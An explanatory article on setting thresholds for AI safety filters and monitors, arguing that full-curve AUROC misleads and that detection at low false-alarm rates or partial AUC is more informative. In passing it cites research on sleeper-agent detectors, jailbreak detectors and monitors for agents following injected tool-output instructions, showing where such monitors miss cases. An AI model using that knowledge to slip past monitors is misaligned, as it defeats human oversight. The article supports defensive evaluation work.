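# Choosing thresholds for AI safety filters when only a narrow range is usable

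## What a filter's threshold does and why few settings are usable

A safety filter is a classifier that scores requests, replies or whole conversations for harm. It is usually a machine-learning model much smaller than the chatbot it protects. The service's operator picks a threshold, and when text scores above it, the filter blocks the text, passes it to a stronger filter or queues it for a human reviewer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs such filters against requests for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, among other things.

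The threshold is the easiest part of a filter to change because changing it doesn't require retraining a model. Lowering it stops more harm but also blocks more harmless people, and raising it does the reverse. At most settings, the filter either blocks too many harmless people or misses too much harm for anyone to run a service that way. Only a narrow range of settings is usable, so comparing two filters is of little use outside that range.

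### From text to a score, and from a score to an action

Many filters are themselves language models whose whole output is one word, "safe" or "unsafe". A bare word gives an operator nothing to adjust. But the model computes a raw value for each candidate word before it picks one, and Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, their account of an open-source filtering platform, turn the two raw values $z$ into a probability:

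$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

Their filter flags the text when this probability reaches the threshold. If the raw values are 2.0 for "safe" and 1.5 for "unsafe", the probability is about 0.38. Wang and Li give 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 as example thresholds. The filter would stop this text at 0.3 but let it through at 0.5 or 0.7.

A filter can also compute its score from the chatbot's internal activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Anthropic built partly from a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of those activations. The probe gives a new score at every token (a word or piece of a word) that the chatbot writes. One odd token can raise the score for no good reason, so the team smooths it by averaging over 16 tokens in training and keeping a running average in use.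 If that average crosses the probe's threshold at any point, the exchange goes to a separate classifier that needs more compute, and the system uses a weighted sum of the two scores to decide whether to refuse. The smoothing matters because a thousand-token reply gives harmless text nearly a thousand chances to cross the threshold.

A flag can trigger a milder action than refusal, and operators can tolerate more false alarms when the action is milder. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a filter for prompts in Bangla, refuses a prompt whose unsafe score is 0.43 or more. It sends a prompt to review if the classifier's label is too uncertain, using a separate uncertainty threshold of 0.45, and allows the rest. It also has a lower refusal threshold, 0.35, for deployments that need to catch more. In *PGuard* (2026), the operator chooses whether a flag only reports the text, interrupts the reply or steers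 it elsewhere. When Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered requests flagged for cybersecurity, biology or chemistry.

### The basic rates and the ROC curve

A filter can flag a harmful item (a true positive) or miss it (a false negative), and it can flag a harmless item (a false positive, or false alarm) or let it through (a true negative). All the usual measures of a filter's performance are ratios calculated from the counts of these four outcomes.

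In *ROC Graphs*, a tutorial for data-mining researchers, Fawcett (2003) uses an example test set of twenty scored items, ten positive and ten negative. If we treat the positives as harmful, a filter with a threshold of 0.54 flags six items, five harmful and one harmless.

| Measure | Other names | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | recall, sensitivity, true positive rate | share of harmful items that the filter flags | 5 of 10, or 50% |
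| False-alarm rate | false positive rate | share of harmless items that the filter flags | 1 of 10, or 10% |
| Precision | positive predictive value | share of flagged items that are harmful | 5 of 6, or 83% |
| Base rate | prevalence | share of all items that are harmful | 10 of 20, or 50% |
| Flag rate | | share of all items that the filter flags | 6 of 20, or 30% |

The detection rate is calculated only from harmful items and the false-alarm rate only from harmless ones, so neither changes just because harmful items become rarer. Precision does fall, and it falls a lot in real traffic, where far fewer than half the items are harmful.

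Each threshold gives a filter one pair of detection rate and false-alarm rate, called its operating point. Fawcett begins with a threshold so high that the filter flags nothing, so both rates are zero. At 0.9 the filter catches its first harmful item, for 10% detection and no false alarms. At 0.54 it reaches 50% detection with 10% false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 0.505 catches only one more harmful item, for 60% detection, but raises the false-alarm rate to 40%. At 0.1 the filter flags everything. Plotting these points with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which radar engineers devised in the Second World War. Random guessing would trace the diagonal. The most common single-number summary of a filter is the area under the whole curve.

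The curve depends only on the order of the scores. A filter whose scores all sit between 0.90 and 0.91 can have the same curve as one whose scores run from 0 to 1. A threshold of 0.5 therefore means nothing by itself, and Fawcett warns that comparing two models at the same threshold is meaningless. A fair comparison sets each model's threshold so that the models match on something else, usually the false-alarm rate.

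### What rules out most thresholds

*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), a study of formal guarantees for safety filters, gives two thresholds for each trained filter. One maximises the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, known as the Youden index. The other equals the lowest score of any known harmful example, which ensures that the filter catches all of them but can also make it flag many harmless items. On Fawcett's twenty items, the first threshold is 0.54. The second is 0.30, at which the filter flags all ten harmful items and nine of the ten harmless ones.

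How many harmless people can a service afford to stop? Very few, in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tells of a prototype that 183 people attacked for an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding one method that unlocked all ten forbidden questions. It also refused too many harmless queries and cost too much to run. A revised version raised refusals by only 0.38%, and a year later Cunningham and colleagues wrote that even this, together with the extra computing, had limited how far the system could be deployed. They tuned most of their own filters to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chats. Their final system flagged 0.05% of queries in a month-long trial on live Claude traffic. (These are flag rates, strictly speaking, but when harm is very rare the flag rate and the false-alarm rate nearly coincide.)

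Operators accept more false alarms where the stakes are higher. At launch, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5's filters fired, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. That figure is an upper bound, and it can't be compared directly with 0.05% of queries because one session can hold many queries. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin", in which the company sets its filters to fire on requests that are probably benign so that fewer dangerous ones get through. This affected people doing legitimate work. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that the weaker model was used on roughly 8% of its tasks, and the share was about 35% on another test, Agents' Last Exam. Those tests are heavy in science and code, so they overstate how often a typical user would have seen this.

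Part of the remedy was to retrain the filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, while the new filter still generally fired on harmful and dual-use research. Retraining gives the filter a new ROC curve, whereas moving the threshold only selects another point on the existing curve. A company can also exempt users it has vetted. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable keeps its cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and organisations with legitimate work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which uses the same underlying model.

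Email filters have the longest public record. Google (2015) wrote that under 0.05% of wanted mail in Gmail landed in the spam folder, and that less than 0.1% of the mail in an average inbox was spam. Bursztein (2018) explained the reasoning in *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks*. Gmail's users hated missing important messages but didn't mind taking a second or two to delete spam if it happened rarely. So the team pushed false alarms down to 0.05% and accepted a slightly higher miss rate, which Bursztein put at 0.1%.

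Google gave the 0.1% as a share of the inbox, while Bursztein gave it as a share of all spam. Suppose 1,000 messages reach an inbox, one of them spam, and the filter catches another 9,000 spam messages. Spam is then 0.1% of the inbox, but the filter has missed only about 0.01% of the spam. A later Google statement, that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, gives a detection rate, which fits Bursztein's version. The 0.05% is unambiguously a false-alarm rate, and it is low for an action as mild as moving a message to a folder where its owner can still find it.

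Reviewers' time also limits how high the false-alarm rate can be. On a service with a million requests a day, nearly all harmless, a 1% rate produces about 10,000 false alarms daily. If each took a person two minutes to review, the work would take about 333 hours, or 42 eight-hour shifts, every day. At 0.1%, it would take slightly more than four shifts. False alarms cause problems even without human review. *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of a filter adapted to a local language, tracks the false-alarm rate because the filter's developers had found in the field that false alarms put users off and raised maintenance costs.

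These pressures all push the threshold up. A minimum detection rate pushes it back down, since a filter that almost never fires protects nobody. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says in a footnote that useful recall requires tolerating some false positives. Each equal cut in the miss rate also adds more false alarms than the last. In Bursztein's made-up example, cutting the miss rate from 0.3% to 0.2% might raise false alarms from 0.3% to 0.42%, and cutting it again to 0.1% might raise false alarms to 2%. An operator who sets both a maximum false alarm rate and a minimum detection rate may find that a given filter has no acceptable threshold.

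Delay matters less directly, mostly because it limits which filters an operator can use. Wang and Li report that 95% of their filter's checks finish within 274.6 milliseconds, which a chat user may hardly notice, but a much larger model would take longer. A service that shows its replies word by word also has to score them before they are complete, with less evidence than the full text would give. The threshold affects delay when flagged items must wait for a second opinion, because the flag rate then determines how many people wait.

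### Two invented filters and one day of traffic

Two hypothetical filters, A and B, guard the same service, which receives one million requests a day. Of these, 100 are harmful and 999,900 are harmless, a base rate of 0.01%. That order of magnitude is realistic for a rare harm. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% showed signs of suicidal thinking, though it warned that such estimates could change substantially.

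The operator will accept a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, or 9,999 harmless requests flagged a day. This limit is twenty times the rate Google published for Gmail, but it still restricts the operator to the leftmost hundredth of the ROC chart's horizontal axis.

| False-alarm rate | Harmless requests flagged per day (rounded) | Detection rate of A | Detection rate of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
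| 0.1% | 1,000 | 55% | 20% |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 62% | 40% |
| 1% (the ceiling) | 10,000 | 66% | 52% |
| 5% | 50,000 | 74% | 80% |
| 10% | 100,000 | 78% | 90% |
| 30% | 300,000 | 88% | 98% |
| 100% | 999,900 | 100% | 100% |

Exactly 100 requests a day are harmful, so each filter's detection rate in percent equals the number of harmful requests it flags per day. At the ceiling, A flags 66 and B flags 52.

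Straight lines join the points on each curve, and an operator can reach any point on these lines by mixing two thresholds. For example, applying A's 0.1% threshold to a random half of the requests and its 0.5% threshold to the other half gives, on average, a false-alarm rate of 0.3% and a detection rate of 58.5%, midway between the two thresholds' detection rates of 55% and 62%.

Between false-alarm rates of 1% and 5%, filter A's detection rate rises from 66% to 74% and filter B's from 52% to 80%. Straight lines between these points cross at a false-alarm rate of 3.8%, where both filters detect 71.6% of the harmful requests.

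## Why the area under the whole curve can pick the wrong filter

The full area under the ROC curve (also called AUC or AUROC) is 1 for a filter that scores every harmful item above every harmless one, and about 0.5 for random guessing. Joining the points on each curve with straight lines gives filter A a full area of 0.896 and filter B 0.954, so an operator who compared only full areas would choose B. But this operator can't exceed a false-alarm rate of 1%, and A detects more harmful items than B at every rate between zero and that limit.

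### What the full area averages

Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, describes two readings of the full area. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, if a tie counts as half. It is also the average detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%. In symbols,

$$\text{AUC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-) = \int_0^1 D(u)\,du$$

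where $S^+$ is the score of a random harmful item, $S^-$ is the score of a random harmless one, and $D(u)$ is the detection rate when the false-alarm rate is $u$.

A small example shows why the share of pairs in which the harmful request scores higher equals the average detection rate across false-alarm rates. Suppose three harmful requests score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four harmless ones score 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The harmful request scores higher in nine of the twelve pairs, so the area is 0.75. The shares of harmful requests that score above each harmless one, from the highest-scoring harmless request down, are 1/3, 2/3, 1 and 1. Each share is the detection rate with the threshold set at that harmless score. Each step down adds a quarter to the false-alarm rate, so the four detection rates count equally, and their average is also 0.75.

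B has the larger full area because that area is an average detection rate across all false-alarm rates. The average weights every false-alarm rate equally, so 99% of the weight falls on rates above the operator's 1% ceiling. A filter that caught nothing below that ceiling could still have a full area of 0.99.

| Range of false-alarm rates | Share of the weight | Contribution to A's area | Contribution to B's area |
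|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 1% | 1% | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| 1% to 5% | 4% | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| 5% to 10% | 5% | 0.038 | 0.043 |
| 10% to 30% | 20% | 0.166 | 0.188 |
| 30% to 100% | 70% | 0.658 | 0.693 |
| Whole curve | 100% | 0.896 | 0.954 |

B's area is 0.058 larger than A's, and 0.035 of that comes from false-alarm rates above 30%, where the service would stop at least 300,000 harmless requests a day. However well A performs below the ceiling, it can't make up the difference, because that range can add at most 0.01 to the area.

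*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC* (2024) gives a formula in which the full area is one minus an average false-alarm rate. The average is taken over all harmful requests, using the false-alarm rate that results when the threshold is just low enough to catch each one. It is 10.4% for A and 4.65% for B. A few harmful requests that are very hard to catch raise A's average. But catching half of the harmful requests takes a false-alarm rate of about 0.09% with A and about 0.92% with B, ten times as high.

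### When the curves cross

The full area is safe to use if one filter's curve is never below the other's. That filter can't have the smaller area, and it is at least as good under any ceiling the operator sets. According to Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, this is the only case in which a ROC graph shows that one classifier is better outright. The curves of A and B cross at a false-alarm rate of 3.8%, so the better filter depends on whether the operator works above or below that rate.

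Provost and Fawcett give an example with two ways of ranking 100 cases, half of them positive. The first method detects a feature that only positive cases have, puts the 20 cases with that feature at the top of the list, and orders the rest at random. The second detects a feature that only negative cases have, puts the 20 cases with that feature at the bottom, and orders the rest at random. Both methods have a full area of 0.70. If the positives were harmful requests, the first method would catch 40% of them with no false alarms, while the second would catch less than 2% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The second method is better only if the filter flags more than half of all cases.

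Hand expects curves to cross often in practice, because developers tend to improve a classifier in small steps and so end up comparing versions that are nearly the same. He cites a 1998 study in which Provost, Fawcett and Ron Kohavi compared several kinds of classifier, including decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods, on ten public datasets. A single classifier matched or beat all the others along the whole curve on only one of the ten. Provost and Fawcett also examined the curves Andrew Bradley published in 1997 for six learning algorithms on six medical datasets, and found no such classifier on any dataset.

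These counts probably overstate the problem for an operator choosing between two filters. A classifier had to beat every rival to count as a winner, which is harder than beating one. Some of the datasets were also small, and curves estimated from little data can cross by chance. However, the full area can favor the wrong filter even when the curves cross well outside the usable range, as it does with A and B.

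An operator who has both filters can use both. Provost and Fawcett propose a hybrid that keeps every classifier that is best under some conditions and switches between them as conditions change. The hybrid's full area is at least as large as that of any component. With a 1% ceiling, though, a hybrid of A and B would always use A.

### The precedent from privacy research

Privacy researchers ran into the same problem with membership inference attacks, which try to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Each attack scores records and applies a threshold, so it has a ROC curve just as a filter does. Researchers mostly judged these attacks by their average accuracy or the area under the whole curve until *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argued for reporting the detection rate at a very low false-alarm rate,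 such as 0.1% or even 0.001%. The paper also recommended plotting ROC curves on logarithmic axes, which stretch out the left-hand edge of the chart so that it is visible.

"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" compares two imaginary attacks that guess whether a person's data was used to train a model. One is always right about 0.1% of people and guesses at random about everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time about everyone. Their average accuracy is the same, but the first seriously breaches the privacy of that 0.1%, while the second is practically useless.

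Real attacks behaved similarly. The simplest one labels a record as training data if the model makes only a small error on it. Against an image classifier, this attack was right about 60% of the time on a balanced test, but it did no better than chance at any false-alarm rate below 20%, and at 0.1% it found no training records at all. It did well at recognising records that were *not* in the training data. Another attack had an accuracy of only 53.5% but found 2.2% of the training records at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The two kinds of measure can also favour the same attack. The new attack that Carlini and colleagues built was the best on both, with 63.8% accuracy and 8.4% detection.

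Other researchers have since followed their advice. For example, *LeakBoost* (2026), a paper on membership inference, uses detection at low false-alarm rates as a main measure and includes the area under the whole curve only so that readers can compare its results with older work.

Only part of this argument applies to safety filters. A privacy attack can succeed by exposing a few people for certain, even if it misses most records. A safety filter that caught only 0.1% of harmful requests would be close to worthless, because every miss matters to its operator. But in both fields, results at high false-alarm rates are irrelevant, and they make up nearly all of the area under the whole curve.

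In a forum post titled *PSA*, a writer with a background in privacy research made this case to people who build classifiers for AI alignment. The writer asked them to report detection rates at false-alarm rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and to use logarithmic axes. An Anthropic article on detecting "sleeper agents", which are models that behave normally until they meet a hidden cue, prompted the post. The detectors in that article had areas under the whole curve of roughly 97% to 99%, so this measure hardly distinguished them. The article included close-up charts of false-alarm rates below 5%, from which the writer could estimate the detection rate at 1% but not at 0.1%. Someone replied with a logarithmic version of the main chart and a table of the missing detection rates.

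Research on safety classifiers has partly moved the same way. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) cites Carlini and colleagues and applies their approach to detecting unsafe text and hallucinations. It reports that letting a model reason before it judges improves accuracy but can reduce detection at strict thresholds. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), which studies attacks that hide instructions in the text a model reads, gives detection rates at false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10% alongside the area under the whole curve. The operator of A and B would accept at most 1%, the lowest of those false-positive rates.

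### High areas and poor detection in AI monitors

*Beyond AUROC* (2026) tested detectors that look for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) in the model's internal activations. The best average full area was 0.962, but under a tight limit on false alarms, no detector averaged a detection rate above 41.6% across the attack families. In 11 of the 16 combinations of detector and model tested, at least one large attack family had a full area of at least 0.85 but a detection rate below 20% at a 5% false-alarm target.

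The study distinguishes two causes of poor detection at usable thresholds. Sometimes the detector ranks attacks badly, so the full area is also low. In other cases, attacks outscore most harmless prompts but not the few highest-scoring ones, which determine where the threshold has to go. This second problem barely lowers the full area.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) examines the gap more closely by comparing monitors that read only the visible text, monitors that read activations, and joint monitors that use both. Gao fixed each threshold before testing, using separate harmless examples, so that the false alarm rate would very probably stay under 5%. The monitors had to detect whether a prompt describes a high-stakes situation in one benchmark, and whether a model is about to refuse a request in another.

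| Benchmark and monitor | Full area | Detection rate | Actual false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes prompts, text only | 0.940 | 38% | 0.3% |
| High-stakes prompts, activations only | 0.945 | 50% | 1.0% |
| High-stakes prompts, joint | 0.957 | 64% | 0.7% |
| Coming refusals, text only | 0.899 | 61% | 4.7% |
| Coming refusals, activations only | 0.934 | 72% | 1.8% |
| Coming refusals, joint | 0.935 | 72% | 2.4% |

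The joint monitors' areas under the curve, 0.957 and 0.935, seem close to perfect, but the monitors missed 36% and 28% of the cases they were meant to detect. Some of these misses occurred because the thresholds were cautious, with actual false-alarm rates well below the 5% that Gao allowed. But on the refusal benchmark, a less cautious threshold would have raised the activation monitor's detection only from 72% to 75%, so caution doesn't explain most of the misses there.

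Choosing by the full area would have given the right monitor on both benchmarks, but the area didn't show how large the differences were. The joint monitor detected 64% of high-stakes prompts and the text monitor detected 38%, yet the joint monitor's area was less than 0.02 higher.

Gao did find one case where the full area fell but performance at the chosen threshold improved. Retraining the refusal monitor to do well at false-alarm rates up to 10% lowered its full area from 0.934 to 0.918. At a threshold meant for 10% false alarms, its detection rate rose from 78% to 81% and its actual false-alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This is weak evidence, because Gao had already seen the test results before trying the retraining, and a version aimed at 5% did much worse than the original.

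In one test, an AI agent reads malicious instructions planted in a tool's output, and a monitor has to predict whether the agent will carry them out. One monitor had an area under the whole curve of 0.92, but at the threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions.

The full area accounts for only part of that result. Gao ran each case ten times and calculated the 0.92 over individual runs, but counted detections and false alarms over whole cases. A case counted as a false alarm if any of its harmless runs crossed the threshold, so the threshold had to be much higher than one meant for single runs. Gao warns against pairing the two figures for this reason. The test also had only 38 positive cases, fewer than the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance. The monitor detected none of them, but with so few cases its true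 detection rate could plausibly be as high as 9%. That would still be very poor, but it is hard to say how much of the failure came from weak ranking at the top and how much from counting by case instead of by run.

### What the full area is good for

As Hand points out, two people who calculate the full area from the same data will get the same number, whereas a team that reports detection at one false-alarm rate could pick the rate that makes its filter look best. (Hand still rejects the measure, mainly because it implicitly weighs the two kinds of error differently for each classifier.) The full area can also help when nobody knows the highest acceptable false-alarm rate yet. If the operator of A and B logged flagged requests instead of blocking them and accepted a false-alarm rate of 5%, B would catch 80 harmful requests a day and A only 74.

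The area under the whole curve is also usually less noisy than a measure limited to low false-alarm rates. In a test with 1,000 harmless requests, the part of the curve below a 1% false-alarm rate depends on the ten that score highest, and replacing two or three of those could change the detection rate a lot. The full area uses all 1,000, so its estimate is steadier, but the operator doesn't need to know how the filter performs over the whole curve.

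The full area is best suited to early research. Someone who wants to know whether a model's activations carry any sign of deception isn't setting a threshold yet, and an area well above 0.5 on new data is reasonable evidence that they do. Gao accepts it for that limited claim. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026), a tutorial on evaluation methods, defends the full area as a convenient stand-in when there are too many models to compare curve by curve.

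Using the full area even as a first screen can rule out a useful detector. For example, a detector might recognise one type of attack, which makes up 5% of harmful requests, without ever mistaking a harmless request for it, and score everything else at random. Its full area is 0.525, barely above the 0.5 of random guessing, but an operator could run it alongside filter A to catch any of those attacks that A misses, without adding false alarms.

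## Measuring only the usable part of the curve

An operator who will never go above a 1% false-alarm rate can stop measuring at 1%. The partial area is the area under the ROC curve between two chosen false-alarm rates, usually zero and the highest rate the operator will accept. Up to 1%, filter A has a partial area of 0.005815 and filter B has 0.0036, so A is better by this measure.

The numbers are small because the strip is only 0.01 wide, so even a perfect filter would score 0.01. Dividing by the width gives the average detection rate inside the strip, which is 58% for A and 36% for B.

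McClish (1989), in *Analyzing a Portion of the ROC Curve*, worked out how to measure only part of the curve for medical tests. The paper's example compared head scans read with and without the patient's clinical history, over a range of false-alarm rates fixed in advance. This matters because someone who chooses the range after seeing the results can sometimes choose one that makes their preferred option score higher.

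### The area as a probability

Like the full area, the partial area has two equivalent readings. Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-Unlabeled Data*, give both. For a range from $\alpha$ to $\beta$, and if no two scores tie,

$$\text{pAUC}(\alpha,\beta)=\int_{\alpha}^{\beta} D(u)\,du=(\beta-\alpha)\,\Pr\left(S^+>S^-\mid t_\beta\le S^-\le t_\alpha\right)$$

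As before, $D(u)$ is the detection rate at false-alarm rate $u$, and $S^+$ and $S^-$ are the scores of a random harmful item and a random harmless one. The thresholds $t_\alpha$ and $t_\beta$ are the ones that produce false-alarm rates of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. (Kumagai and colleagues divide by the width $\beta-\alpha$ from the start, so their version is the average detection rate.)

When the range starts at zero, the condition on the right means that the harmless item is among the highest-scoring share $\beta$ of all harmless items. A's 58% is therefore the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless request from the top 1% of harmless requests. That top 1% contains the harmless requests that look most harmful, such as a toxicology student's question about nerve agents. The area under the full curve mostly compares harmful requests with recipes and homework,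 which any decent filter scores low.

The estimate comes directly from test data. Suppose an operator tests a filter on 1,000 harmless requests and 50 harmful ones, with a ceiling of 1%.

1. Sort the harmless requests by score, highest first, and keep the top 1%, which is ten requests.
2. For each of the ten, count the harmful requests that score higher. Say the counts are 20, 24, 26, 27, 29, 30, 30, 31, 32 and 33.
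3. Add the counts and divide by the number of pairs. The sum is 282 and there are 500 pairs, so the average detection rate is 56.4%.
4. Multiply by the width of the range, 0.01, to get a raw partial area of 0.00564.

If the test had 1,050 harmless requests, the top 1% would be 10.5 requests. Software such as *pROC* (Robin, Turck and colleagues, 2011) handles the fraction by drawing straight lines between the points of the curve and cutting the last line at the ceiling. The areas of A and B come from the same method.

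### Putting the area on a scale from 0.5 to 1

A raw area of 0.0058 means little to someone who doesn't know the range. McClish's rescaling is meant to fix this:

$$\text{rescaled area}=\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{\text{pAUC}-\text{min}}{\text{max}-\text{min}}\right)$$

Here "min" is the partial area for random guessing and "max" is the partial area for a perfect filter, both measured from zero to $\beta$. Guessing covers a triangle of area $\beta^2/2$, and a perfect filter covers the whole strip, which has area $\beta$. With a 1% ceiling, min is 0.00005 and max is 0.01. For A, the fraction is (0.005815 − 0.00005) / (0.01 − 0.00005), or 0.579, and the rescaled area is 0.790. The rescaled area for B is 0.678.

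A rescaled area of 0.5 means that the filter does no better than guessing within the range, and 1 means that it is perfect there. This familiar scale can make a filter look better than it is. Robin and colleagues tested predictors of poor outcomes in 141 patients who had bled around the brain, allowing a false-alarm rate of at most 10%. The best predictor, a standard neurological scale, had a raw area of 0.031 out of a possible 0.1, so it caught an average of 31% of the patients with poor outcomes across that range, but its rescaled area was about 0.637. When the false-alarm ceiling is as low as 1%, doubling the rescaled area and subtracting one gives roughly the average detection rate.

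Values near 0.5 are even easier to misread. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tested methods for working out whether one language model derives from another, and reported rescaled partial areas up to a 5% false-alarm rate. One older method scored 0.487 on one group of models. The formula also gives 0.487 to a method that finds nothing at false-alarm rates below 5%, and the older method found none of the related models at a 1% rate.

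The rescaling can also hide the value of a specialised detector, such as the one that recognises a single type of attack, which makes up 5% of all harmful requests, and guesses at the rest. Its rescaled partial area up to a 1% false positive rate is 0.525, the same as its full area. Its advantage is much easier to see in its average detection rate over that range, which is 5.5%, compared with 0.5% for guessing.

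Software doesn't always make clear which version it computes. The *roc_auc_score* function in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, returns the rescaled area when the user sets a maximum false-alarm rate. For filter A, 0.0058, 0.58 and 0.79 are all correct values of "the partial area up to 1%". The average detection rate, 0.58, seems the best one to report, because a reader can use it without knowing a formula.

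### Floors, boxes and other regions

Either a ceiling on false alarms or a minimum detection rate can mark off the usable part of the curve. In cancer screening, a missed tumour is usually worse than an unnecessary biopsy, so doctors may rule out any test that catches too few tumours. Jiang and colleagues (1996), in *A receiver operating characteristic partial area index for highly sensitive diagnostic tests*, proposed a measure that covers only the part of the curve above a minimum detection rate. According to Carrington, Fieguth and colleagues (2020), in *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data*, Jiang's team set the minimum at 90% and compared a computer program with radiologists at telling malignant growths from benign ones on mammograms. The program was significantly better in that region (p = 0.03), although the difference in full area was not significant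 (p = 0.21).

This measure suits an operator who must catch at least nine in ten harmful requests and wants to know how many harmless people that would affect. It reverses the ranking of A and B. Averaged over detection rates from 90% to 100%, A's false-alarm rate is 71% and B's is 29%. At exactly 90%, B stops about 100,000 harmless requests a day and A about 417,000. No ordinary service could run either filter at such high detection rates, but a laboratory that screens a small number of orders for dangerous DNA might.

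Some users have both a ceiling and a floor. The World Health Organization requires rapid antigen tests for COVID-19 to detect more than 80% of infections with fewer than 3% false alarms, and it wants community screening tests for tuberculosis to detect more than 90% with fewer than 30%. Chaibub Neto, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *A novel estimator for the two-way partial AUC*, use these rules to motivate a measure that counts only the area inside the box formed by the two limits. They also give a simple way to compute it:

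$$\text{two-way area}=P_{\text{ceiling}}+P_{\text{floor}}-\left[\text{AUC}-(1-c)f\right]$$

The ceiling on false alarms is $c$ and the floor on detection is $f$. $P_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the ordinary partial area up to the ceiling, and $P_{\text{floor}}$ is the area under the curve and above the floor. These two areas overlap in the box, so adding them counts that overlap twice. The bracket is the area they cover together, which is the full area under the curve minus the block below the floor and to the right of the ceiling. The formula holds only if the curve passes through the box. Otherwise the two-way area is zero.

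With a 1% ceiling and a 50% floor, A's two-way area is 0.0058 + 0.3960 − 0.4008, or about 0.0010. The box has an area of 0.005, so A fills about 21% of it. B fills only 0.2%, because it doesn't reach 50% detection until a false-alarm rate of 0.92%.

At the 1% ceiling, though, B meets both limits and catches 52 harmful requests a day to A's 66, so it is worse than A, but far less than a hundred times worse. The two-way area measures how much room a filter leaves the operator inside the limits. An operator who needs only one acceptable threshold can check whether the curve enters the box and then compare detection at the ceiling.

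Walter (2005), in *The partial area under the summary ROC curve*, objected to partial areas in general. Working with curves that pool the results of many studies, Walter found that the partial area was sensitive to differences between those studies and made tests harder to compare. The partial area also lacks a symmetry of the full area, which is both the average detection rate over all false-alarm rates and the average share of harmless items let through over all detection rates. Only the first of these interpretations carries over to the partial area. Walter preferred the full area on balance. That may be right for pooled medical studies, but it doesn't help an operator who would make the wrong choice by relying on the full area.

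Carrington and colleagues tried to restore the symmetry. Their "concordant" partial area takes a piece of the curve, measures the area beneath it and the area to its right, and averages the two:

$$\text{pAUC}_c=\frac{1}{2}\int_{x_1}^{x_2}D(u)\,du+\frac{1}{2}\int_{y_1}^{y_2}\left(1-D^{-1}(y)\right)dy$$

The piece runs from false-alarm rate $x_1$ to $x_2$ and from detection rate $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $D^{-1}(y)$ is the false-alarm rate at which the filter reaches detection rate $y$. The concordant areas of all the pieces of a curve add up to its full area, so the measure is good for showing how much each piece contributes.

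This measure adds little for choosing between A and B. Up to the 1% ceiling, the area beneath A's curve is 0.006 and the area to its right is 0.659, so the second term almost entirely determines the result. The result is 0.333 for A and 0.261 for B, almost exactly half of each filter's detection rate at the ceiling, so it is simpler to compare the detection rates themselves.

All of these measures require somebody to supply the limits. Sandro Morasca and Luigi Lavazza, who study software defects, propose deriving the region from a performance criterion instead. One of their criteria requires the classifier to beat a random one that flags items at the base rate. This leaves the part of the chart where the false-alarm rate is below the base rate and the detection rate is above it.

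That may work where a fair share of program modules have bugs, but it is too strict when harm is rare. With a base rate of 0.01%, the region stops at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, or about 100 harmless requests a day. The operator of A and B can tolerate a hundred times as many. Morasca and Lavazza also offer the option of setting a minimum correlation between the classifier's flags and the true labels, and 0.35 is a common rule of thumb. Neither A nor B reaches 0.35 at any threshold. A's highest correlation is about 0.17, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, where it flags 55 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones. Another option is a limit on the total cost of errors, which is a more natural criterion for a safety filter, provided the operator can say what each kind of error costs.

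### Giving each tenfold step equal weight

A partial area with a high upper limit on the false-alarm rate has the same problem as the full area, on a smaller scale. If the range runs from zero to 10%, nine tenths of the weight falls on false-alarm rates above 1%. Over that range, B's average detection rate is 72.5% and A's is 71.8%, so B again scores higher.

In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic used a different weighting in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They measured the area under the curve for false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10%, plotted on a logarithmic axis, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. They wanted to measure performance at low false-alarm rates because it determines whether a filter is fit for production. They considered the full area unreliable for this purpose and the detection rate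 at any single false-alarm rate too noisy.

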